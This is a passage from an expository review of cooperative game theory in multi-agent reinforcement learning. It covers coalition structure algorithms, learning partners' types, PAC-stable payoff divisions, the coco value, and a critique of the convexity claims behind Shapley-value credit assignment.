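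For twenty agents, the program checks 524,288 structures, about one in a hundred million, but it guarantees only a twentieth of the best total. Improving the guarantee requires checking more structures. If each of n agents is worth 1 alone and every larger coalition is worth nothing, the best total is n, but with three or more agents the program finds a total of only 1. Checking one more structure, in which all agents work alone, roughly doubles the guaranteed share. Sandholm and colleagues also proved that no other choice of 2ⁿ⁻¹ or fewer structures gives any guarantee, because it leaves out at least one coalition, which might be worth far more than all the others.

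Dynamic programming finds the best structure without listing all of them. Elkind and colleagues describe the first such method, which Yeh published in 1986. If the best arrangement of a group splits it into two parts, each part must itself have the best possible arrangement. Let f(S) be the most that the members of S can earn in total, either as one coalition or as several. For any group of two or more agents,

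f(S) = max { v(S), max [ f(S′) + f(S″) ] },

where the inner maximum runs over all ways of splitting S into two parts, S′ and S″. The program computes f for single agents, then for pairs, trios and so on, and records the best choice for each group.

Suppose A, B, C and D earn 10 each alone, C and D earn 30 as a pair, every other pair earns 15, every trio earns 35, and all four together earn 45. A and B earn more apart than as a pair, so f(AB) = 20, and f(CD) = 30. Splitting the four agents into AB and CD therefore gives 50, which is more than the 45 they earn together, and no other split gives more. The program then looks up its choices for the two halves, leaving A and B on their own and keeping C and D together.

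With twenty agents, this method compares about 1.7 billion splits instead of 5 × 10¹³ structures. The work roughly triples with each added agent, and the program gives no answer until it finishes. Another method, by Talal Rahwan and colleagues, groups the structures into classes by the sizes of their coalitions. With ten agents, one class contains all structures made of a pair and two coalitions of four. No structure in this class can be worth more than the highest worth of any pair plus twice the highest worth of any coalition of four. If the program has already found a structure worth at least this much, it skips the whole class. It can stop at any time and return the best structure found so far, but in the worst case it has to check every structure.

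The fastest exact solvers combine the two methods. *Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) presents a solver that was faster than the earlier ones it was compared with on all nine kinds of randomly generated games tested. The solver's dynamic-programming component, which determines how long the hardest games take, needed 1.7 seconds for 20 agents and nearly an hour for 27. At that rate of growth, 30 agents would take about a day.

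Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*, say exact solvers can handle at most around 30 agents. Their algorithm, SALDAE, handles thousands but isn't guaranteed to find the best coalition structure. It starts from one structure, generates new ones by splitting a coalition or merging two, and continues from the best of these. Whenever it finds a new best structure, it also checks the structures on a path between the old best and the new one, in case one of them is even better.

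All these programs take the worth of each coalition as an input, and 30 agents can form more than a billion coalitions. Researchers could draw the worths at random for their experiments, but for real teams somebody has to measure or predict them. The programs also assume that a coalition is worth the same however the outsiders are grouped. A structure with the highest total may still be unstable. In Game 3, where any two robots can do the only job, some pair could always earn more by leaving, however the earnings are divided.

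### Learning partners' abilities by working with them

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010), in *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, studied agents that don't know how capable their potential partners are. They had first presented the approach in 2004. Each agent has a hidden type, such as good, medium or bad at its trade. It knows its own type and assigns a probability to each possible combination of the other agents' types. A coalition's earnings depend on its members' types, the action it chooses and chance. The agents know how likely each outcome is for any given types and action, so they only have to learn the types.

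In Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's example, a good carpenter can build houses with either of two electricians, called X and Y here. A successful ambitious project earns 1,000, a successful moderate one earns 500, and a failed one earns nothing. The chances of success depend on which electrician the carpenter works with.

| Electrician's type | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
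|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% |
| Bad | 10% | 70% |

The carpenter believes X is good with probability 0.5, medium with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.2. An ambitious project with X therefore succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54 and earns 540 on average, compared with 415 for a moderate one. The carpenter believes Y is good, medium or bad with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. An ambitious project is again the better choice, and it earns 430 on average.

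Suppose the carpenter tries an ambitious project with X and it fails. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each type by that type's chance of failure, which gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The carpenter now thinks X is good with probability 0.22, medium with probability 0.39 and bad with probability 0.39. The best project with X is now a moderate one that earns 391, so Y is now the more promising partner.

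The agents repeatedly negotiate, form coalitions, carry out projects and update their beliefs. Each agent sees only the results of its own coalition. Because earnings are uncertain, coalition members agree on fractions of the earnings instead of fixed payments. They also have to agree on which project to carry out, since members with different beliefs may prefer different ones.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier adapted the core to this setting. An arrangement is in the weak Bayesian core if no group of agents could agree on an action and shares that would make every member, given its own beliefs, expect to earn more. Such an arrangement may be stable only because the agents underrate one of the others. If nobody works with that agent, nobody finds out how good it is, and they have no reason to change partners.

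An agent therefore has to balance trying partners to learn about them (exploration) against working with those that currently look best (exploitation). In principle, it should value an agreement by its share of the immediate earnings plus the future benefit of what it will learn. But it can't choose its coalition alone, so it also has to predict which agreements the others will accept. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier considered an exact solution infeasible and developed several approximations.

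The most successful method estimates the value of information. Suppose the carpenter knows that electrician X is medium, so either project with X earns 400 on average, and thinks electrician Y is good with probability 0.3, medium with 0.2 and bad with 0.5. An ambitious project with Y earns only 370 on average and a moderate one 390, so a carpenter who considered only the next project would stay with X. But if Y is good, an ambitious project with Y earns 800 on average, 400 more than one with X. The method multiplies this gain by its probability, 0.3 × 400 = 120, and adds the result to 370. The total of 490 exceeds the 400 from X, so the carpenter tries Y, provided that both electricians would accept the same share. The method exaggerates how much the carpenter learns by assuming that a single project reveals Y's type completely, but it counts the gain from only one later project.

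Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested the approximations in simulations with five or ten agents that formed companies to bid for software projects. Each agent was an interface designer, a programmer or a systems engineer. The agents knew one another's roles but not one another's skill levels. A company needed skilled members in several roles to earn large profits. Each experiment had 30 runs of 500 stages. The agents began some experiments with equal probabilities for all skill levels and others with misleading beliefs, which gave a probability of 0.7 to a wrong type for every other agent.

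The table shows what the agents earned per stage over the last 50 stages, as a percentage of what agents that knew all the types earned. In these experiments the agents could negotiate for 50 rounds at each stage.

| Method | 5 agents, equal | 5 agents, misleading | 10 agents, equal | 10 agents, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 50 | 46 | 77 | 74 |
| Treat the likeliest types as certain | 92 | 41 | 70 | 55 |
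| Consider only the next project | 28 | 35 | 62 | 58 |
| Look one stage ahead | 29 | 27 | 40 | 43 |
| Value of information, looking one stage ahead | 29 | 26 | 42 | 46 |

Misleading initial beliefs hardly affected the value-of-information method, but with five agents, the method that treats the most likely types as certain lost more than half its earnings. That method did very well with five agents and equal probabilities, and the agents quickly found good partners and stayed with them. They also settled in the Bayesian core in 27 of those 30 runs, compared with none of the 30 runs using the value-of-information method.

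The agents learned enough to choose good partners without identifying everyone's type. In the ten-agent experiment with misleading beliefs, agents that used the value of information earned 74% of the fully informed agents' reward. Yet after 500 stages, in 82 of the 90 pairs of an agent and a possible partner, the agent still gave wrong types a probability of at least 0.5.

What the agents learned also helped them in new tasks. In another simulation, five bandits spent 400 stages on small robberies that suited pairs, then 100 stages on a train robbery that needed three particular bandits. Agents that used the value of information earned the most in both phases, even when they didn't know which task would come next. In a separate comparison with an earlier negotiation method, agents that did not learn earned almost nothing.

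In each experiment all the agents used the same learning method, and they learned only from the results of their projects. They did not infer anything from other agents' offers, and they did not make threats or hide their abilities in order to get better terms. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier left such tactics out because computing an equilibrium of the full bargaining game was practically impossible. The experiments show that agents can learn which partners to choose, but not how well the method would work against agents that try to exploit it.

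### Stable divisions from a sample of coalitions

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's agents have to know how types determine earnings. In *Learning Cooperative Games*, Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015) assumed only a record of some past coalitions and what each earned. They consider missing information a bigger obstacle to using cooperative game theory than computational difficulty.

In their model, coalitions come from some unknown probability distribution D, and a central authority sees a sample of them with their worths. It wants a division x that is probably stable, meaning that

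Pr[ x(S) ≥ v(S) ] ≥ 1 − ε,

where S is a new coalition drawn from D. If ε is 0.05, at most 5% of the coalitions drawn in this way could gain by leaving. The sample may happen to be unrepresentative, so the authority accepts a small probability δ that its division misses this target.

The authority could satisfy the condition by paying everyone far too much. Balcan and colleagues therefore look for the division with the lowest total that gives every sampled coalition at least its worth. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. They proved that the method works for every transferable-utility game. The payments add up to at most v(N) if the game has a core, and otherwise to at most the smallest total that would make all coalitions stay.

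In Game 3, every pair and the trio are each worth 60. Suppose the sample contains only AB and AC, and payments can't be negative. The cheapest division that gives both pairs their 60 is (60, 0, 0). B and C receive nothing although they could earn 60 together, so this division is good only if they rarely team up. If the sample contains all three pairs, the cheapest division gives each player 30. This costs 90, so somebody outside the game would have to contribute the 30 that the trio does not earn.

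A modest sample is enough because the authority has to find only n payments, even though there are about 2ⁿ worths. The necessary sample size depends on a measure of the problem's complexity, which *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) proves is at most n.

Learning the worths can be much harder. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein had shown in 2006 that learning games in which each coalition either wins or loses generally requires a sample that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Balcan and colleagues found some kinds of games that are easier to learn, including those, like Game 1, in which a coalition's worth is the sum of what its pairs earn. With twenty agents, such a game has only 190 pair earnings to learn, instead of more than a million coalition worths.

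The guarantee covers only coalitions like those in the sample. As Balcan and colleagues note, if all the observed coalitions have at most two members, the division is likely to be stable against pairs but may not be stable against trios. Self-interested agents don't leave at random. If B and C notice that they could earn 60 together, they have a reason to team up even if they rarely did so before. Agents that are still learning also change their behaviour, so an old sample may not represent the coalitions they form later.

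Researchers later applied the same idea to hedonic games, where agents have preferences over their partners but no earnings to divide. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) credits Jakub Sliwinski and Yair Zick with the first such work, in 2017. In *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026), Cohen asks what a fixed set of data must contain for this to work. In Cohen's example, a consulting firm assigns staff to project teams using only records of past projects, because trying out new teams would cost too much. A consultant may belong to several teams at once. Any two consultants benefit equally from working together in a given team, and each consultant's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from all their teammates.

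Cohen looks for Nash stable structures, in which no consultant would gain by switching teams alone. The core considers groups that leave together to form a new team. Neither requirement implies the other, because Nash stability also counts moves into a team whose members would not want the newcomer. If the records show how much each pair benefited, they need to cover the situations that one consultant's move could create. For instance, if a move would create a finance team of a certain size, the records must include a past finance team of that size. Cohen proved that this condition is enough to find an approximately stable structure and that no weaker condition is enough, however large the dataset. If the records show only each consultant's total benefit, Cohen's method needs a stricter condition.

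Balcan and colleagues take the distribution of coalitions as given and guarantee stability only against coalitions drawn from it, whereas Cohen's condition specifies which possible moves the data must cover. Cohen's result does not apply directly to transferable-utility games, because the agents in it cannot pay one another to stay.

### The coco value of two-player games

When there are only two agents, one method computes both what they should do and how they should divide the proceeds. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, explain it with two hot-dog vendors who each choose between the airport, with 80 customers a day, and the beach, with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Each cell of the table gives vendor 1's profit first.

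| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn 400 in total. They could earn 680 if vendor 2 went to the airport, but vendor 2 would then get only 80 and would want compensation.

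The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, determines the compensation by splitting the game into two parts. If a cell pays a to vendor 1 and b to vendor 2, then

(a, b) = ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) + ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2).

The first part is a team game, in which both vendors always receive the same amount. Its best cell gives each of them 680/2 = 340. The second part is a zero-sum game, in which vendor 1 receives 40 or 20 at the airport and 260 or 100 at the beach, depending on where vendor 2 goes. Vendor 1 chooses the beach, vendor 2 does the same to limit the loss, and the minimax value is 100 for vendor 1 and −100 for vendor 2. Adding the two parts gives a coco value of (440, 240). Vendor 2 goes to the airport, and vendor 1 pays 160 of the 600 it earns to vendor 2. Each ends up with 140 more than if both had gone to the beach.

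The coco value also accounts for how much an agent would lose by carrying out its threat. Suppose robot A earns 10 and robot C earns nothing, but C can block the road so that A earns nothing either. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's minimax rule, each robot alone is worth 0 and together they are worth 10, so the Shapley value gives them 5 each, however much C would lose by blocking the road. If C would lose 2, the coco value gives A 6 and C 4. If C would lose 20, it gives A 10 and C nothing, because blocking the road would hurt C more than A. This answers Shapley's objection that the minimax rule gives too much weight to self-destructive threats.

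Kalai and Kalai showed that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five axioms. One is that giving a player an additional strategy can never reduce that player's value, which is not true of Nash equilibrium payoffs. Every game has exactly one coco value, and a computer can calculate it efficiently. But it applies only if the two players can make binding agreements and side payments, and care only about their average payoff, not about risk.

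Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, extended the coco value to Markov games with two agents. Their method is a version of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-term reward that follows from each action in each state. Here the table has an estimate Q₁ for the first agent and Q₂ for the second, for each state s and each pair of actions a. After the agents act and see their rewards r₁ and r₂ and the next state s′, the program updates each estimate:

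Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [ rᵢ + γ cocoᵢ(s′) ].

The learning rate α determines how far one experience changes the estimate, and γ determines how much future rewards count. To find cocoᵢ(s′), the program treats the current estimates for state s′ as a payoff table like the vendors' and computes agent i's coco value from it. The updated estimate therefore includes the side payments that the agents would make in later states.

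Sodomka and colleagues proved that the estimates converge. The sum Q₁ + Q₂ follows ordinary Q-learning for a single team, because the two coco values always add up to the best joint total. The difference Q₁ − Q₂ follows Q-learning for zero-sum games. Both forms of Q-learning are known to converge. By contrast, Nash-Q, which looks for a Nash equilibrium in each state, converges only under very special conditions, as Kuhnle, Richley and Perez-Lavin (2023) note in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*.

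This approach is hard to extend to three or more agents. *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) points out that any number of players can split their game into a team part and a zero-sum part, but a zero-sum game with more than two players has no simple minimax value. The amount one agent can secure depends on whether the others team up against it. In 2019, Shiran Rachmilevitch proved that the two-player axioms, combined with a mild requirement about players that contribute nothing, are inconsistent in larger games.

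Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* defines a value for any number of players that agrees with the coco value when there are two. When all players know the game, it coincides with an older solution by Shapley, Nash and John Harsanyi, which Kuhnle and colleagues also use for learning agents. Computing that solution involves splitting the players into two opposing sides in every possible way and finding how much more one side can secure than the other. The remaining steps are turning the results into a worth for each coalition and taking the Shapley value. This restores a single answer, but only by assuming that all the outsiders act as one opponent. With twenty agents, it also requires solving 524,287 zero-sum games, and a learning method that worked state by state would have to solve that many in every state.

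## The case against shared rewards, 2019 to 2020

Engineers who train a team of agents usually give every agent the whole team's reward instead of dividing it, so that no agent can gain at another's expense. *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls this the shared reward approach, and calls a Markov game with a single team reward a global reward game. It argues that transferable-utility games give such teams a better foundation and also suit coalitions that compete with one another. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in 2020. Its abstract mentions only the problem of credit assignment, and the claim about competition appears in the appendix.

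### The argument

Non-cooperative theory assumes that each agent maximises its own reward, and it predicts a Nash equilibrium. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the agents no explicit reason to cooperate. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), later illustrated the point with the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners are held separately. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. If both confess, each serves two years, and if neither does, each serves one. Confessing shortens a prisoner's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both confess and serve two years.

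Designers can change this outcome by changing the rewards. If each prisoner cared about the total number of years served, both would stay silent. The shared reward does the same for learning agents. Each still maximises its own reward, but all the rewards are identical.

Wang and colleagues find three faults in shared rewards. The approach does not explain how to credit individual agents, equal credit may slow learning, and they think the approach is difficult to extend to harder problems, such as competition among coalitions. They say transferable-utility theory can solve all three problems because it covers how to divide agents into coalitions and how to divide payoffs among each coalition's members.

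The premise about Nash equilibrium is partly right. In Game 1, the three robots earn 120 a day together. If they split whatever they earn equally, all three working is an equilibrium, because C's income would fall from 40 to 20 if it stopped. But all three idling is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't imply that selfish learners will reach the better one.

Cooperative theory avoids the difficulty by assuming binding agreements. Wang suggests in the thesis that the prisoners' dilemma would disappear if the prisoners could communicate, because they could then make such an agreement. The agreement would also need enforcement, because a prisoner who has promised to stay silent would still serve a year less by confessing. Wang assumes that some means of enforcement exists. An engineer who controls all the agents can easily provide one, but can also set their rewards directly. The assumption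 matters more, and is harder to satisfy, when the agents have different owners.

### Credit without cooperative theory

The thesis describes a team of three in which two agents contribute nothing. With a shared reward, these two receive as much as the agent that does the work, so they may learn that their useless actions are good. Robot C had the same problem in the first section, where it received 60 on a day when it idled and 20 on a day when it worked.

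Several researchers had already proposed ways to give agents individual credit. In 2004, Yu-Han Chang, Tracey Ho and Leslie Kaelbling used a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, to infer each agent's contribution from the team reward. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer had earlier proposed the difference reward, which compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had done something else:

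D_i(a) = u(a) − u(c_i, a_−i).

Here a lists all the agents' actions, u is the team's reward, c_i is a default action for agent i (such as idling), and a_−i lists the other agents' actions. C would receive 60 − 60 = 0 for the day it idled and 20 − 0 = 20 for the day it worked.

Wang and colleagues wrote that non-cooperative theory might explain shared rewards but not individual ones. A proof in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that the theory can explain one kind of individual reward, the difference reward. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus a term the agent cannot affect, so when the agent changes its action, both rewards change by the same amount. Each agent therefore benefits from the same changes of action under difference rewards as under a shared reward, and the two games have the same equilibria in non-random strategies.

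Both are potential games, in which a single number, here the team's reward, rises or falls by the same amount as an agent's own payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996 that such a game has an equilibrium in non-random strategies. Wang and colleagues cite this result to justify the kind of policy their learning method searches for.

Unlike Shapley values, difference rewards need not add up to what the team earned. When all three robots work, A receives 120 − 20 = 100, B receives 80 and C receives 60, for a total of 240, twice the team's earnings. The difference reward counts only what an agent adds when it joins last, which Garrido-Merchán identifies as a single term of the Shapley formula. The full Shapley value, (50, 40, 30), adds up to 120. An engineer can hand out 240 points as a training signal, but owners sharing a real income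 of 120 cannot pay out 240.

### The shared reward as an equal split

Wang and colleagues show that a shared reward amounts to dividing the team's reward equally. Let v^π(N) be the long-run reward of all n agents under their joint policy π. Agent i looks for the policy π_i that maximises v^π(N). Dividing this quantity by n does not change which policy is best, so the agent could equally maximise

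x_i = v^π(N)/n.

These credits add up to v^π(N), so the division is efficient in the sense of cooperative game theory. In Game 1, a robot that receives 120 and a robot that receives 40 have the same best policy.

The derivation assumes that agents have no costs of their own. Suppose C's owner pays 25 a day for its electricity, and the team's daily takings rise from 60 to 120 if C joins A and B. If C's reward is the whole takings, it gains 60 by working, so it works. If its reward is a third of the takings, it gains only 20, which is less than the electricity costs, so it stays idle. The result is therefore correct within the model but does not carry over to agents whose owners pay separate bills.

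Wang and colleagues say that the Shapley value must lie in the core and therefore guarantees convergence to the highest team reward, while an equally shared reward has no such guarantee. An equal split can indeed lie outside the core, even in a convex game. If the town's only job is worth 60 and needs both A and B, splitting the 60 equally among A, B and C gives A and B 40 between them, but they could earn all 60 without C.

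But this concerns only whether agents would want to leave, and in a global reward game they cannot. A joint policy that maximises a third of the team's reward also maximises the whole. The real danger is that the learners get stuck before they find this policy, which Shapley payments do not prevent. Suppose all three robots in Game 1 are idle. A robot that starts work alone adds nothing to the team's reward, so it gains nothing under a shared reward, an equal share or a Shapley payment. Wang and colleagues assume that the team reaches its maximum if each agent maximises its own Shapley credit. Here each robot already does so, given what the others are doing, but the team earns 0 instead of 120. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method may reach only a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves.

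The claim that equal credit slows learning is more plausible, and only experiments can settle it. Wang and colleagues cite Tucker Balch's work on robot teams from the late 1990s and report faster learning in some of their own tests, which the next section describes. However, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) later found in *SHAQ* that once every agent acts optimally, giving all agents equal credit is one valid solution, whatever their roles. In Game 1 this would mean 40 each, although the classical Shapley value is (50, 40, 30). Under that solution, individual credit differs from an equal split only while some agent is still making mistakes.

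### The extended convex game

Wang and colleagues' model, the extended convex game, keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of a Markov game and adds coalitions in two stages. In the first stage, an oracle that can observe the whole environment and each agent's characteristics sorts the agents into coalitions. It also sets contracts that specify the credit each agent will receive for its best long-run contribution to its coalition. In the second stage, each agent chooses its policy to maximise its coalition's long-run reward.

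The worth of a coalition S is the most that its members can earn over time:

v*(S) = max E[ r₁(S) + γ r₂(S) + γ² r₃(S) + … ],

where the maximum is over the members' joint policies, r_t(S) is the coalition's reward at step t, and E is the expected value. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If each step is a day and γ is 0.9, robots A and B, which earn 60 every day, are worth 60 + 54 + 48.6 + … = 600. If nothing else changes from day to day, every worth in Game 1 is multiplied by ten, and the Shapley value becomes (500, 400, 300).

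The extended convex game adds an account of how a coalition earns its worth, which the classical model leaves out. The worth comes from policies that the agents can learn.

The model has one further condition, which says that two coalitions with no members in common never lose by merging:

v*(S∪T) ≥ v*(S) + v*(T).

Wang and colleagues derive from this a theorem that the grand coalition always has a division in the core and earns at least as much as any other coalition structure. A corollary is that the Shapley value is in the core. They conclude that a global reward game is an extended convex game in which the oracle has put all agents in the grand coalition. Dividing a payoff is then the same problem as assigning credit, so solutions to the first can serve as solutions to the second.

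In *SHAQ*, Wang and colleagues renamed the model the Markov convex game and required stability in every state. A division meets this stricter requirement, the Markov core, only if no coalition could earn more by leaving at any point. The robots' division would have to be stable both on mornings when most parcels suit A and B and on mornings when most suit B and C.

Nobody built the oracle, and Wang and colleagues admit that it would be hard to implement. They also admit that even a working oracle could not handle random disturbances not covered by the information it had when it assigned the coalitions. If A broke down on the second day, the contracts would still be based on A working. Wang and colleagues suggest an oracle that learns from past events and regroups the agents at every step, but say it could be difficult to prove that such a process converges.

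### What happens to the rivals

A model of competition must let coalitions affect one another. Wang and colleagues require coalitions to be "independent" but do not define the word. In the thesis, Wang takes it to mean that coalitions share no members, and separately assumes that outsiders' policies do not change a coalition's value. The formula for v*(S) already needs this second assumption, because it includes only the policies of the coalition's members.

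In a Markov game, the next state depends on the actions of all agents, so outsiders can change what a coalition will earn later. If C can block the road, the long-run reward of A and B depends on whether it does, and v*(AB) is undefined until C's policy is specified. Von Neumann and Morgenstern specified the outsiders' behaviour with their minimax rule, and Ray and Vohra did so with a Nash equilibrium between coalitions. The extended convex game has no such rule, so it cannot represent the market from the second section, in which a merger between two firms raises the third firm's earnings from 9 to 16.

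The merging condition also leaves the coalitions with no reason to remain rivals. Starting from any coalition structure, the oracle can keep merging coalitions without lowering the total until only the grand coalition remains, so rival coalitions can at best match the grand coalition's total. Sandholm and colleagues wanted to find good coalition structures, so they concentrated on games in which mergers can reduce the total. Wang and colleagues instead make the grand coalition's reward the objective, which turns the problem back into one with a single team.

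True convexity would rule out competition even more thoroughly. Suppose that coalitions compete for a fixed prize, so that whatever S does not win goes to the other agents:

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S,

where N∖S contains all agents outside S. In a core division, S receives at least v(S) and the other agents receive at least v(N∖S). These two minimum amounts already use up v(N), so each side receives exactly its worth. The same is true when S is a single agent. Every coalition is therefore worth exactly the sum of what its members are worth alone, and nobody gains from an alliance.

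A contest for a fixed prize in which alliances help has an empty core, so it cannot be convex. Game 3 is an example, because any two robots can win the 60 and leave the third with nothing. Garrido-Merchán describes an empty core as the formal meaning of an unstable alliance. A framework that assumes convexity therefore excludes every fixed-prize contest in which alliances help.

The 2019 experiments did not test the claim about competition either. In one task three agents had to cover three targets, in another three predators chased a prey, and in the third up to twenty cars had to cross road junctions without colliding. Each task had one team and one global reward. The prey was the only opponent, and it moved at random. Wang and colleagues list regrouping agents at each step and going beyond global reward games as future work.

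### Superadditive games under the name "convex"

A separate problem with the theorem and corollary is that the printed merging condition defines superadditive games, not convex ones. Convexity also restricts coalitions that share members, and the core guarantees depend on this stricter requirement. The three-robot games from the first section show the difference. If the same jobs arrive every day and outsiders cannot interfere, each becomes an extended convex game under the printed definition. The table gives daily amounts.

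| Game | Worth of AB, AC, BC | Worth of ABC | Convex? | Core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 60, 40, 20 | 120 | Yes | Many divisions | (50, 40, 30), in the core |
| Game 2 | 60, 60, 0 | 60 | No | Only (60, 0, 0) | (40, 10, 10), outside the core |
| Game 3 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | No | Empty | (20, 20, 20) |

All three games are superadditive. Game 3 is a counterexample to the theorem because its core is empty. Game 2 is a counterexample to the corollary because its Shapley value is outside the core. Garrido-Merchán illustrates both cases with equivalent games, a vote and a market for gloves.

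In one step of the proof, Wang and colleagues cite Shapley's result that every convex game has a nonempty core, but they mistakenly apply it to games that are only superadditive. The rest of the proof correctly shows that if any coalition structure has a division in the core, the grand coalition has one too. The claim that no other structure earns more than the grand coalition also holds, because it requires only superadditivity.

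In the thesis, Wang defines convex games correctly and notes that a superadditive game need not be convex. Wang then restricts the definition to coalitions with no members in common, which reduces it to superadditivity, but still calls the games convex. Later, Wang applies this weaker condition to overlapping coalitions and derives that an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it. This conclusion is false in Game 3, where C adds 60 to A alone but nothing to A and B together. *SHAQ* uses the same condition to claim that the optimal Shapley value lies in the Markov core, and Game 2 is also a counterexample to that claim.

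The first author and new collaborators later renamed the class superadditive in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). According to a footnote, considering only disjoint coalitions relaxes a convex game to a superadditive one. The new name fits the condition, but the guarantee about the core no longer applies. The paper still describes the Shapley value as intuitively a solution to the stability of a team, which Game 2 contradicts.

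In the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues also confuse the two classes in another way. They write each game as a weighted sum of basic games, each of which gives one unit to every coalition that contains a particular set of agents. Game 1, for instance, has weights of 60 for the pair AB, 40 for AC and 20 for BC. They state that a superadditive game never has negative weights. But Game 3, which is superadditive, has a weight of 60 for each pair and −120 for the trio, since the three pairs would otherwise give the trio 180 instead of 60. Games with no negative weights are always convex, because each basic game is convex and sums of convex games are convex. Wang and colleagues then consider only positive weights, which restores the guarantee about the core, but only for a much narrower class of games than the superadditive ones.

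If v* is convex, both 2019 results hold, so the core is not empty and the Shapley value lies in it. Requiring the full inequality would therefore repair the theorem, but an engineer would then need to know whether a given task satisfies that inequality. One way to check is to compare how much agent i adds to a coalition before and after agent j joins. With twenty agents, this takes about 50 million comparisons in each state, and each comparison uses the best joint policies of four coalitions.

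Convexity often fails when agents can replace one another, as the two loaders can in Game 2. The predators in the 2019 experiments may be partly interchangeable too, because the bonus for catching the prey is the same no matter how many take part. Wang and colleagues do not report what smaller coalitions could earn in any of their tasks.

Shapley payments can still be useful for training despite the error. When agents have a single owner, no group can leave, so Garrido-Merchán treats the core as a diagnostic rather than a constraint. He prefers the Shapley value as a learning signal because it always exists and changes only slightly when the coalitions' worths change slightly. The missing guarantee matters more when agents have different owners, who can take them elsewhere.

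### Who joins which team

The claim that non-cooperative theory extends badly to competing coalitions is too strong if taken literally. When the teams are fixed, an engineer can give each agent its team's reward and train the teams against each other. In 2017, Ryan Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, for settings that mix cooperation and competition.

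The case against shared rewards is stronger when agents can choose their teams. In Aumann and Drèze's voting example, D stayed outside the winning coalition of E, F and G, yet its presence moved half the prize from G to E and F. A reward of 60 for the winning team does not account for that shift. Fixed team rewards can show how well E, F and G play together, but not whether they would stay together or how much G would have to give the others to keep them.

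The main questions in cooperative theory are which coalitions form and what each agent is paid. A solution to the extended convex game consists of a coalition structure and a payment for each agent, so the designer does not have to fix either in advance. This is the strongest reason to prefer the game to team rewards. In the 2019 model, however, the oracle makes both decisions, and the agents never choose their partners or negotiate their shares.

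Defenders of non-cooperative theory can reply that joining a team and paying its members are also actions. Economists had long modelled them this way, including in the bargaining procedures of Hart and Mas-Colell, Perry and Reny, and Ray and Vohra. Garrido-Merchán works through the simplest case, in which two agents take turns to propose how to split one unit. Each refusal delays the agreement by a round, which multiplies its value by δ, a number below 1. Let σ be the share that a proposer keeps. An agent that refuses becomes the proposer in the next round, which is worth δσ to it now, so the current proposer has to offer that much. It follows that

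σ = 1 − δσ, and therefore σ = 1/(1 + δ).

If the robots are dividing 60, the first proposer gets 40 when δ is 0.5 and 30.15 when δ is 0.99. Very patient agents therefore split the total almost equally without anyone imposing it, while the order of moves matters a great deal when agents are impatient.

An engineer can add the same kinds of moves to a Markov game. Robots could propose a coalition and a division of its payoff, and accept or refuse proposals. The state would record their agreements, and the environment would enforce the payments, so a robot could not accept a share and later keep everything. Each robot would again maximise its own reward. Researchers began training agents in such environments in 2020.

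This approach handles effects between coalitions without a partition function, because the environment determines each coalition's earnings from everyone's actions. It also does not need the value of every possible coalition, of which twenty agents can form more than a million. But the result can depend on details such as who proposes first, and learners can still get stuck. For example, if every robot refuses every offer, none gains by making an offer or by being the only one to accept.

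Designers can therefore still use non-cooperative games for coalition formation. Before they choose the negotiation rules or train any agents, they can use cooperative theory to work out which agreements would survive if any group were free to leave. They can then compare the trained agents' behavior with that prediction. If the robots in Game 2 settle on (40, 10, 10), for example, either the rules prevent A and B from leaving together, or the two have not yet learned to do it.

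## Algorithms that pay each agent its Shapley value, 2020 to 2022

Wang and colleagues presented a learning algorithm, SQDDPG (Shapley Q-value deep deterministic policy gradient), alongside their case against shared rewards. It trains a team that receives a single reward and tries to credit each agent with its Shapley value. Some of the same researchers introduced a second algorithm, SHAQ (Shapley Q-learning), in 2021. Calculating a Shapley value requires the worth of every coalition, but a team in training earns rewards only with all its agents present.

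### How SQDDPG works

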